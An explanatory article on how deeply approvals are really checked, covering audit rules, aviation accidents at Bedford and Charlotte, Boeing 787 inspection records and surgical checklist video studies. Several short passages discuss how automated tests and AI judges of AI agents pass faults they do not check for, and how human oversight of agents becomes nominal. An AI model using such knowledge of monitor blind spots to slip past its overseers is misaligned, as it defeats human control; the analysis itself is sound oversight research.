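# How deeply approvals are checked: nominal sign-off by people and by automated systems

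## What an approval record shows and what it leaves out

An approval is a recorded decision that lets an action, a document or a product go ahead. A mechanic signs for an inspection before an aircraft flies, a judge signs a search warrant, a bank employee releases a payment, and a programmer accepts a colleague's change to software. Organisations ask for approvals mostly because people overlook their own mistakes and someone else may catch them. The approver can also be a program, such as a test suite (automated tests that software must pass) or an AI model that grades another model's output.

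An approval protects people only if the approver verifies what they are approving, which means comparing it with evidence that could show it to be wrong. But a person can sign a form without reading it, and that form is just as valid as one they studied for an hour before signing, and usually looks the same.

### What the record contains

Approval records tend to contain little detail. The US rule on electronic signatures for food and drug records, eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, requires a signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The stated meaning shows whether someone signed as a reviewer or an author. The rule does not require the record to include which documents a reviewer opened or which tests they ran.

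Software developers keep a somewhat fuller record. On GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, the entry for a review holds the reviewer's account, the verdict, the time, and an identifier for the exact version of the code. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, reviewers must also include text if they ask for changes or only comment, but text is optional if they approve.

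Financial auditors face the same problem when they judge a company's internal checks. Many of these checks are management reviews, in which a manager might compare each month's revenue with the forecast and investigate large differences. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, warned in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a manager's signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the auditing profession, repeated the warning and listed what to examine instead, including the steps the reviewer took to find and resolve differences, the information the reviewer used, and the reviewer's competence and authority. Asking management about the review is not enough on its own.

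### Verification, depth and coverage

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *verification*, following the quality standard ISO 9000, as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a thing meets specified requirements. A reviewer who approves something because they trust its author may be right, but they have not verified it, since trust is not objective evidence.

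Checks vary in depth and coverage. NIST's *depth* entry defines it as the rigour and level of detail with which an assessor applies a method, and ranks it as basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's guidance on assessing security controls describes coverage as the scope or breadth of the check. A lawyer who reads 20 of 200 contracts clause by clause checks in great depth but covers 10% of them, while one who glances at the title page of all 200 has full coverage and almost no depth.

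A manager who compares a company's total revenue with the forecast has covered every sale, but can miss errors that cancel out, such as an overstatement in one shop and an equal understatement in another. For this reason, the PCAOB treats an analysis by location or product line as normally more precise than an analysis of the total.

A nominal approval is formally valid and recorded but rests on little or no verification. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls human oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and contrasts this with a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. There is no sharp boundary between a shallow check and a nominal one, but a workable test is whether the check could have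 led to a rejection if the item had the kind of fault the approval is meant to stop.

### A thousand requests and two reviewers

Suppose that 1,000 payment requests arrive and 10 are faulty, so the base rate of faults (the share of faulty items before anyone checks) is 1%. Ruth reads every request and rejects the 10 faulty ones. Paul reads none of them, but he knows that about 1% are usually faulty, so he rejects 10 at random. Each request he rejects has a 1% chance of being faulty, so he catches 0.1 faulty requests per batch on average. In about nine batches out of ten, he catches none.

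| | Ruth | Paul (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 990 | 990 |
| Requests rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty requests caught | 10 | 0.1 |
| Faulty requests approved | 0 | 9.9 |
| Sound requests rejected | 0 | 9.9 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 1% |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that a check catches. Ruth's is a hundred times Paul's, even though their logs contain the same totals. Among the 990 requests that Paul approves, 9.9 are faulty on average. That is 1%, the same share as before his review, so the review's only effect is to make about ten people with sound requests apply again.

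The arithmetic is general. Write *b* for the base rate of faults, *d* for the detection rate, and *f* for the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

share rejected = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

For Ruth this gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. For Paul it gives 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01. The log supplies only the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. An approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how deeply a reviewer checked. To interpret it, we also need the base rate of faulty requests. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 requests has missed 10 faulty ones if 10 are faulty, but a perfect reviewer would also approve all 1,000 if none were. In live work, nobody knows the base rate without checking the requests.

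Good results don't show how carefully requests were checked either. If none of the 1,000 requests were faulty, every request Paul approved would be sound, but his method would be no better than before. Under the auditing standard that PCAOB cites, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts may not conclude from that alone that the company's checks work, and must test the checks directly.

An approval rate can also hide checks that did take place. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides on US government applications to wiretap or search for foreign intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that in 2025 the court approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and modified the orders in eight. But the government has to submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants the court to take up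 a matter, and it often revises or withdraws the proposal after the court raises questions. The count of final applications starts after that exchange. Of the 257 proposals, which include physical searches, the court granted 157 (61%) unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, wrote to the Senate that press reports often cited an approval rate above 99%. Yet over three months of that year, 24.4% of the matters before the court ended with substantive changes as a result of its inquiries or actions. He conceded that deciding which changes are substantial, and whether the court alone caused them, can be a judgement call. The changes are decent evidence that someone at the court read the applications, but they don't give a detection rate because they don't show how many flawed applications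 were approved.

### What would tell the two reviewers apart

The most direct evidence would be the detection rate, but calculating it requires knowing which requests were faulty, and in live work nobody knows that. One way around this is to place known errors, called seeded faults, among the real items and count how many the reviewer catches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends such tests for people who oversee AI agents.

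A list of the evidence each reviewer consulted would also help. Ruth can produce the invoices she opened and her notes comparing them with delivery slips, whereas Paul would have to make his evidence up.

A short review time can show that a reviewer did not read the requests. If Paul cleared the 1,000 requests in an hour, he had an average of 3.6 seconds for each and cannot have read them. A longer time is much weaker evidence that he read them, because he could have left a form open while doing something else.

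Finally, a second person can repeat the check. Rereading only the ten rejections in each pile will turn up ten faulty requests in Ruth's and, most likely, none in Paul's. If an approver rejects nothing, the second person has to search the approvals instead, where faults are rare and a small sample may well contain none.

### Fraud, honest error and deliberately light checks

People often mistake nominal approval for fraud, in which the signer knows that the statement is false, as when a mechanic writes that he measured a part he never touched. A nominal approver may sincerely believe that an earlier colleague or a computer has already done the check, or may regard the signature as a formality.

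Between 2016 and 2019, for example, Australia's automated Robodebt system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Its account doesn't suggest that staff knowingly made false statements about particular debts, but their nominal approvals still resulted in widespread injustice.

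The wording of an approval record affects whether signing without checking counts as fraud. Someone who signs "approved" without looking has claimed very little, so they have hardly made a false statement. If the wording is "I compared the invoice with the delivery slip", the same signature is a lie. This is one argument for asking approvers to state how thoroughly they checked.

In an honest error, the approver checks and still misses the fault. Breast cancer screening has unusually good data on this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each image. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the standard practice a sensitivity, or detection rate, of 73.8%,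 so two radiologists together missed about a quarter of the cancers. They correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a measure called specificity.

A missed cancer in that trial and a scan that nobody looked at could leave the same entry in a patient's file. A detection rate below 100% therefore doesn't prove that approval was nominal. It should be compared with the rate that a careful check of the same material achieves, which nobody has measured for many kinds of approval.

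An organisation may also decide openly that a light check is enough because the stakes are low. Under the rules that PCAOB describes, an auditor of a company with many sites may skip specific testing of controls at some of them if those sites, alone or together, present no reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. The auditor must reconsider if contrary information turns up. The board's inspectors also found audit firms that had left out sites without establishing a reasonable basis for doing so. Leaving a site untested is legitimate when the auditor has assessed the risk beforehand and that assessment is open to challenge.

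Reid and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, while irreversible or high-impact actions would still go to a person. The proposal depends on sorting the actions correctly, so the sorting also needs more than a nominal check.

### Empty checks by people and by machines

Conscientious people can also give nominal approval. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or task that repeats without consequence, so the hundredth identical request gets less attention than the first. Later experiments on warnings and rare faults bear on how strong this effect is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. EDPS argues that when an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, whoever signs it.

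The usual remedy is a second signature, which helps only if the second checker does not rely on the first checker's result or assumptions. If Paul approves whatever Ruth has approved, the record contains two names even though only one check took place. Automated checks need the same independence. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI model is a poor judge if it tends to make the same errors as the system it is evaluating.

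Automated approvals can also be nominal. For example, a shop's software must never refund more than the customer paid, but its test suite only requests one ordinary refund and confirms that the program finishes without an error message. A version that refunds double the price passes. The record correctly shows that the suite ran and passed, but no test checked the refund against the amount paid.

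*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a pilot study of checks on AI agents, states that a fixed automatic test passes any error it does not check for. One of the study's tests checks whether an agent's answer appears anywhere in the text the agent retrieved, so a wrong name from the same page would pass. Approval from such a test is therefore good evidence about the faults it covers, but no evidence about others. Simple tests can still be useful. In the pilot's 47 runs, they produced eight of the nine corrections the researchers observed, at no extra running cost.

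AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, have made these questions more pressing because they can submit work faster than people can read it. Reid and colleagues add that in systems of several agents, activity compounds with the number of agents. If an organisation still requires a person to approve every item, people can keep up with the agents only by approving work they haven't fully read.

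## Aviation: pre-flight checks and maintenance inspections that were not done

Aircraft recorders log the position of the controls throughout a flight, so investigators can compare the checks a crew should have made with how the controls moved. This is seldom possible in other fields. After one accident in 2014, investigators could make this comparison for nine months of the same crew's flights.

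### The accident at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, the two pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the flight controls locked. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire. Both pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died. The fullest account is *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

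The elevators, ailerons and rudder are the hinged control surfaces that make a plane pitch, roll and turn. On a parked G-IV, a gust lock holds them still so that wind cannot damage them. The crew releases the lock with a red handle on the control pedestal.

The crew did not do two checklist items that should have revealed the lock. The first, for starting the engines, is to release the handle. The second, just after the engines start, is a flight control check, in which a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder from stop to stop to confirm that they move freely. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of any checklist in the roughly 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the plane reaching the runway.

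The G-IV also had a mechanical safeguard. With the gust lock on, an interlock was supposed to stop the throttle levers at about 6 degrees, where the engines give too little power for significant acceleration. On nine other G-IVs, investigators could push the levers to between 18 and 24 degrees with the lock on. Gulfstream had changed the geometry of the mechanism from earlier models, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted a review of three engineering drawings as proof that the new design met the rules. Nobody ran a functional test of the design. The NTSB concluded that a drawing review was not enough for so complex a system. The review covered only the intended design, and the fault was in how the finished parts behaved.

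During the take-off, the pilot flying could move the power levers only about half as far as usual. He switched on the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and power rose close to the target. He said he couldn't move something any further, apparently the levers, and his colleague didn't reply. At 60 knots the crew should have confirmed that the elevators were free, but neither pilot seems to have noticed that they weren't moving.

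At about 129 knots, one second after the call to lift the nose, the pilot said the lock was on. He repeated this six times in the next 13 seconds. One of the pilots cut hydraulic pressure to the controls, probably to free the lock. Some G-IV pilots did this on the ground, but it was unlikely to work at take-off speed. The crew began braking about ten seconds after the first remark and reduced power four seconds after that. The plane left the runway at 151 knots. According to the NTSB, the crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had braked and cut power together at any time up to about 11 seconds after the first remark.

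### What the crew had done on earlier flights

The plane also had a quick access recorder, which stores a copy of the flight data on a removable card. The card held data from 176 take-offs, including the last one, going back to 31 August 2013, all flown by the same two pilots. The NTSB counted a control check as complete if all three types of surface moved from stop to stop, and as partial if only one or two did.

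The NTSB found that the crew had done complete flight-control checks before two of the previous 175 take-offs and partial checks before 16. Before the other 157, they did not fully move any of the surfaces. Some accounts of the accident give three complete checks, possibly because the NTSB also said that the crew omitted complete checks before 98% of the take-offs, which would imply three or four. The exact figure is 173 out of 175, or 98.9%.

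The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* lists the take-offs that had a check. Dividing them into four equal groups shows when the checks took place:

| Take-offs | Complete check | Partial check | No surface fully moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | 2 | 9 | 33 |
| 45–88 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| 89–132 | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| 133–176 | 0 | 2 | 42 |

The crew did most of their checks near the beginning of the list, and both complete ones were among the first 14 take-offs. They seem to have been losing the last of the habit, although they were already skipping most checks in the first group. Both pilots took refresher courses in September 2013, but the list has no dates, so it can't show whether the courses had any effect.

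On all 175 earlier take-offs, the elevators began to move at between 60 and 80 knots, as they should, so the gust lock was off each time and a control check would have found no locked elevator. At Bedford, even a partial check would have revealed the lock, because it holds all three types of control surface.

### Skipped checks in the wider industry

The NTSB found no data on how often other business aviation crews skipped the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between January 2013 and December 2015. The data came from operators that routinely analyse recordings of their ordinary flights.

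For each control surface, the analysts calculated the smallest reading that would count as full movement, based on the mechanism's tolerances and the sensors' accuracy. A surface passed if it moved fully in both directions. On 22,458 flights (15.62%), crews made a partial check, in which only some of the required surfaces passed. On another 2,923 flights (2.03%), no surface passed. Together these make up 17.66% of flights. The second group may include pilots who moved every control but stopped short of full travel, as well as crews who forgot or ignored the check.

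The accident had little lasting effect on the combined rate of partial and missing checks, which was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the last three months of that year. The share of flights with no valid check did fall, from 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report.

NBAA used anonymous data, which makes it easier for operators to share their recordings but meant the analysts could not interview the pilots. It blamed a lack of professional discipline among some crews. That may be right, but the recordings contain only control movements, which can't establish the crews' reasons. NBAA also noticed that manufacturers describe the check differently for different models, so some pilots may have made a partial check because they misunderstood the manual.

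The study counted flights, not pilots, so its published totals do not show how many crews were involved. The subtitle of *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016), a Flight Safety Foundation article, states that nearly one-fifth of business pilots "habitually neglected" the checks. The aircraft in the study made about 379 flights each on average, so eight aircraft whose crews never made a valid check could account for all 2,923 flights without one. Hundreds of crews who each forgot now and then could also produce that number.

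The sample may not be typical either. According to NBAA, only about 1% of business operators had a flight data monitoring programme. Operators who choose to monitor their flights are probably more careful than the rest, so the true rate of skipped checks is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

The Bedford crew were unusual compared with the average in the later study, although the NTSB had suggested they might not be. They did not fully move any control surface on about 90% of their flights, compared with 2% in the sample. There could still be other crews like them, because an average does not show how individual crews behaved.

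### How a qualified crew stops checking

Both Bedford pilots were experienced and had completed G-IV refresher training within the previous nine months. One had logged about 18,500 hours and the other had reported 11,250. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, alcohol and illness as factors. The less senior pilot evidently knew how to do a complete control check. A contract pilot who had flown with him several years earlier remembered him doing one before each flight, though without reading from the checklist.

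The NTSB's explanation is *procedural drift*, a growing gap between written procedures and what people do. A crew repeats a check for years without finding a problem. The check seems less and less important, so they start to skip it and put the effort into something else. Nothing goes wrong, and skipping it eventually becomes normal. Experiments on habituation, covered in a later section, give some support to the first step. The later steps depend on nobody intervening.

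At a large airline, pilots often fly with colleagues they have never met, so they have to follow the standard procedure to work together. The Bedford pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, and a contract pilot had last flown the plane more than a year before the accident. If both drifted from the procedure in the same way, neither would have found the other's behaviour strange.

Their employer had no good way of noticing either. In its manual, the company required pilots to complete all checklists and threatened to dismiss anyone who wilfully disregarded procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing this, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The flight recorder was already collecting the necessary data, but the company did not analyse it.

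Outside auditors approved the company's safety management in 2010 and again, at a higher level, in 2012. In the second audit, they confirmed that the company had suitable checklists and that pilots' annual simulator tests covered their use. They did not watch a flight, because none was scheduled during the audit. Auditors working this way can find that a checklist is missing, but they cannot tell whether crews ignore the ones they have. Pilots may well behave differently when someone is watching, and the NTSB conceded that an observer on board might not have seen the full extent of the problem. It still recommended that auditors verify how crews use checklists.

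This account is partly conjecture, because both pilots died and no colleague had flown with them recently enough to describe their reasons. The NTSB called the omissions intentional and habitual because they were so consistent, but said it did not know whether the crew consciously skipped the check on the last flight. The recordings cover only nine months, so we can't tell from them when the habit began.

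Skipped checks are common among airline crews too. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49% of which involved at least one intentional deviation from procedure. Most of these deviations are presumably harmless, but pilots get little warning of which ones will cause harm.

A pilot can also go through a checklist but skip a critical check. The NTSB safety alert *Flight Control Locks* (2015) describes a pilot who crashed a small Cessna on take-off in 2013 with a pin locking the controls. He said he had performed the checklist but had not checked that the controls were free, because he was afraid of knocking his tablet off its mount.

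Bedford is loosely a case of nominal approval. The crew cleared the plane for take-off without doing the check that the manual required, but neither pilot claimed on the voice recording to have done it. In aircraft maintenance, by contrast, people have to sign for their work.

### Required inspections and Air Midwest flight 5481

Some maintenance tasks can cause a plane to crash if done wrong, and US airlines designate these as *required inspection items*. Someone must inspect the work before the plane flies again, and under federal rules that person may not be the one who did it. The NTSB says the purpose is to provide "a second set of eyes".

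NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) describes how maintenance checks failed on an Air Midwest Beech 1900D, a 19-seat propeller plane. On the night of 6 January 2003, a contract mechanic in Huntington, West Virginia, checked the tension of the cables that move the elevators. He had never done this job on a Beech 1900D, and the quality assurance inspector on duty was training him. The tension was too low, so he adjusted the cables.

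The maintenance manual had no separate procedure for adjusting tension, so mechanics were required to go through the whole procedure for setting up the elevator controls. The mechanic and the inspector discussed which steps to leave out, and the mechanic skipped nine that applied to the plane. The inspector later said he didn't think the manufacturer meant people to follow the entire procedure for this job, and that they had not followed all of it before.

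One of the skipped steps, calibrating a sensor for the flight data recorder, would probably have revealed the mistake. The calibration begins with moving the elevator to 14 degrees in the nose-down direction. After the adjustment, the elevator could move only about 7 degrees that way, so the mechanic could not have completed the step. He thought the calibration was unnecessary. The inspector thought the plane had no flight data recorder, although the unit was readily visible in the cargo compartment.

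The maintenance form did not show this. It had an entry for low cable tension with a required-inspection stamp, a note that the mechanic had adjusted the tension according to the relevant section of the manual, and a statement that the operational check was normal. Both men had stamped it. A reader would have concluded that one man had followed the procedure and the other had confirmed the result.

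The inspector came back after the adjustment, moved the elevator by hand with a measuring board attached, and judged its travel to be within limits. The NTSB found from tests and flight data that the travel could not have been within limits. The mechanic moved the controls from the cockpit, but nobody stood at the tail to see how far the elevator moved.

The plane then made nine flights without trouble. On 8 January it took off from Charlotte, North Carolina, with 19 passengers and much more weight towards the tail than on those flights. Its centre of gravity was well behind the permitted limit, though the airline's method of estimating weights had put it within the limit. The nose rose steeply, and the pilots could not bring it down even with the control column fully forward. All 21 people on board died. According to the NTSB, neither the restricted elevator nor the loading would have caused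 the accident on its own.

Unlike the Bedford crew, these pilots had checked their elevators before take-off, and the flight data recorder captured the movement. The check did not reveal the faulty adjustment, which shortened the control column's total travel by only about an inch. Three pilots who later tried both settings on a test plane reported no noticeable difference. Moving the column can show that an elevator is stuck, but someone has to measure the elevator's travel at the tail to find out whether it moves far enough. In February 2003 the manufacturer added such a measurement to the end of the procedure.

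The inspector had trained the mechanic and agreed to the omissions, so his inspection was not an independent check. The rule prohibited him only from inspecting work he had performed himself, and the FAA investigated his conduct and found no violation. The NTSB recommended that the FAA prohibit inspectors from inspecting a task on which they had just trained the mechanic.

The inspector's stamp was a nominal approval for the nine skipped steps, since there was no work to verify. His examination of the elevator is better described as a failed check, because reading the measuring board correctly might have led him to reject the work. The form was misleading, but the evidence doesn't suggest deliberate falsification. Both men told investigators they had considered the steps unnecessary, and the NTSB attributed the errors to inadequate training and supervision and a failure to follow the procedure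 diligently.

### The Boeing 787 inspection records

In a more serious case, Boeing told the FAA in April 2024 that it might not have completed required inspections on some 787 Dreamliners at its South Carolina factory. The inspections cover electrical bonding and grounding where the wings join the carbon-fibre fuselage. According to the German broadcaster DW, they help ensure that electricity flows safely between parts of the aircraft.

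In May, the FAA announced an investigation into whether Boeing had completed the inspections and whether employees "may have falsified aircraft records" (NPR, 2024). The aviation magazine FLYING reported Boeing's discovery that employees had recorded required tests as completed without performing them. The Seattle Times' *Boeing 787 employees falsified inspection records; FAA opens probe* (2024) treated this as Boeing's admission of falsification. The FAA had not made that finding when it opened the investigation.

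The matter came to light because an employee noticed an irregularity in the testing and told his manager, according to a company memo quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *FAA investigating whether Boeing falsified 787 inspection reports*. Boeing said the missed inspections posed no immediate danger to aircraft in service. It began reinspecting the 787s still in production and preparing a plan for those already flying.

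The allegation here is falsification, which goes beyond the nominal approval at Air Midwest. Reinspecting the electrical connections can't show whether the allegation is true, because they might be sound even if nobody had tested them.

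## Medicine: surgical checklists and double checks of medication

Surgical teams also use a checklist, which a nurse usually ticks off in the patient's record. The team is supposed to go through it aloud, so a camera and microphone can record the check, much as the flight recorder captured control movements at Bedford. Researchers in Denmark and Belgium have compared such recordings with the ticks.

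### The three phases of the checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items in three phases, and each phase comes just before a step that is hard to undo.

Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. ACHC's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2024), an American accreditation body's copy of the form, requires at least a nurse and an anaesthetist to be present. The patient confirms their identity, the procedure, the surgical site and their consent. The staff confirm that someone has marked the site and checked the anaesthetic machine and drugs, and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also review allergies, breathing difficulties and the risk of heavy bleeding.

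The time-out takes place just before the first cut and includes the surgeon. WHO asks all team members to introduce themselves by name and role. They then confirm the patient, the site and the procedure, and raise any concerns. At sign-out, before the patient leaves the operating theatre, the team confirms which procedure it performed, checks the instrument count and discusses the patient's recovery.

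Talking through a surgical checklist as a team is part of the safety measure. An anaesthetist may have checked a patient's risk of heavy bleeding, but a surgeon who hasn't heard about it can't prepare for it.

### Forty-five operations on video

For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues studied one gynaecological theatre at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, from August to October 2021. A system called the OR Black Box recorded video and sound of 47 operations. The researchers excluded two, one because the sound failed and one because the patient withdrew consent.

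The theatre used a local version of the checklist with 28 items: 15 at sign-in, eight at the time-out and five at sign-out. The list appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse was responsible for ticking every item. The researchers scored three things separately:

- *Compliance* is whether the team carried out each phase at the right time.
- *Quality* is the percentage of checklist items that the team completed.
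- *Engagement* is the percentage of people in the room who had paused and were paying attention. Someone opening instruments or using a phone did not count.

Despite its name, the quality score measures coverage, because it counts how many items the team dealt with. The engagement score comes closer to measuring depth, though people can stand still without paying attention. A team could read out all 28 items, answer one wrongly and still score 100% on all three measures.

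| Phase | Performed: video | Performed: record | Items completed: video | Items completed: record | People paying attention: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 86% |
| Time-out | 100% | 100% | 47% | 95% | 77% |
| Sign-out | 80% | 93% | 57% | 92% | 66% |
| Overall | | | 47% | 89% | 76% |

The records were perfectly accurate about whether each patient had a sign-in and a time-out, but much less accurate about what happened during those phases. They showed 89% of the items as completed, compared with 47% on video. A manager who checked only whether the phases took place would have missed this discrepancy.

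The median time-out lasted about 42 seconds, enough for about five seconds on each of the eight items, but teams covered fewer than four items on average. All 45 teams confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure. Only three introduced themselves, although the records showed introductions in 43 operations. In ten operations, anaesthetic staff discussed critical events that might arise, although the records showed this discussion in 40.

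The records were sometimes wrong about whether sign-out took place at all. Nine operations had no sign-out on video, but only three had none in the records, so nurses must have recorded at least six sign-outs that the researchers could not find on the video.

At sign-in, nurses ticked all five of the following items in 31 operations and none of them in the other 14: the risk of inhaling stomach contents, antibiotics, blood loss, the display of scans, and the anaesthetic machine check. On video, teams discussed the risk of inhaling stomach contents in 30 operations, antibiotics in five, blood loss in two, and the scans and the machine check in one each. The nurses probably ticked the five items as a group instead of following the conversation. They also failed to record some checks that teams did make, since teams confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations but the nurses recorded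 this in only 39.

### Checks that nobody spoke aloud

The researchers counted an item as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the 47% is a poor estimate of how many safety steps the staff carried out. For instance, the staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthetic machine but almost never said so, and those checks counted as missing.

Staff counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they began closing the wound. The study's definition of sign-out excluded counts made that early, so only 15 of the 36 sign-outs included one. The limit makes sense because an early count may no longer be right when the surgeon closes the wound.

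If we credit the teams for the oximeter, the machine and the counts in all 45 operations, a rough calculation from the item totals raises the video score by about ten percentage points, to around 57%. That is still far below 89%. Staff may have silently checked other things, and they sometimes dealt with sign-in items before the patient arrived, so the true gap could be smaller.

A tick can therefore mean either that the oximeter works or that the team confirmed together that it works. Most of the ticks for that item may have been true in the first sense, but nearly all were false in the second, which is the one WHO designed the checklist for.

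The study covers one operating theatre and mostly planned daytime operations. The staff knew about the cameras, which might have made them more careful than usual, although the system had been running for nearly a year by then. Møller and colleagues found that the scores for paying attention and for covering the checklist items were significantly linked only at sign-out.

### Similar gaps in other hospitals

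*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) used the same recording system for 212 endovascular procedures, in which surgeons work inside blood vessels. The teams began a time-out in 87.7% of the procedures. They reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but the recordings showed that they completed 46.8%. The median was 15 items reported and seven observed. These figures are almost identical to those for the Copenhagen time-outs, but this is partly a coincidence because the hospitals used different lists.

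More experienced surgeons were less likely to begin the time-out and less thorough when they did. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) repeat its suggestion that, through habit, using the checklist may have become a matter of ticking boxes for administrators. They also note that teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. Raters found no significant difference in communication or engagement between the teams using each format.

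The largest gap between recorded and observed compliance comes from a hospital's audit of its own practice. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, report that patient notes showed 100% compliance, while observers in the operating theatre found 3.5%. After the hospital replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign and coached staff, observed compliance rose to 63%.

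Compliance can mean that a team began a phase, completed most of the items or did everything as intended, so the figures don't show that this hospital was more than ten times worse than the one in Copenhagen. No team in Copenhagen completed more than 72% of the items on video, so the hospital there would have scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule. Singer, Molina and Li (2016), in *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance*, applied a strict standard and found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases.

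Some hospitals do better. One US hospital had reported 97.6% compliance, but audio recordings showed that staff executed the checklist precisely 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. In *The OR Black Box*, a much larger video study, Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) scored 3,879 planned operations at one referral centre. The scores were 81% for compliance, 84% for engagement and 67% for quality.

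### Whether the checklist saves lives

If surgical teams often tick the checklist without going through it, studies that rely on those ticks may underestimate what the checklist can do. This possibility is central to a long dispute about whether the checklist saves lives.

The case for the surgical checklist began with *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, and the UK's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

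The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures before the change with 106,370 after it, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

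The checklist may have had an effect even though the difference was not significant. A difference of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would amount to about 64 fewer deaths among the later patients. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half, as in the WHO study, but they are compatible with a smaller benefit.

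Urbach and colleagues gave several reasons why the earlier results might have overstated the benefit. Staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, and other improvements could have happened over the same months. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results.

Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, argued instead that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used", in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more from mid-2010, but Leape thought that gaming was universal and that nobody could determine the true figure. On this view, a mandate gets boxes ticked without the conversation the checklist was designed to prompt. He also doubted that any effect would appear within three months, although the study had counted operations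 from three to six months after each hospital introduced the checklist.

### What evidence would support Leape's explanation

Leape's explanation holds only if Ontario's teams often ticked the list without going through it. The hospitals' own compliance figures can't show whether they did. The best direct evidence is *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which Urbach co-wrote. It reports interviews held in 2011 with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said nurses had a reason to do so, because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead.

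The interviews show that false ticks occurred but not how common they were. The researchers invited 913 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually unhappy with the checklist or unusually keen on it. The Danish and Belgian recordings make widespread false ticks more plausible, but were made in other countries about a decade later.

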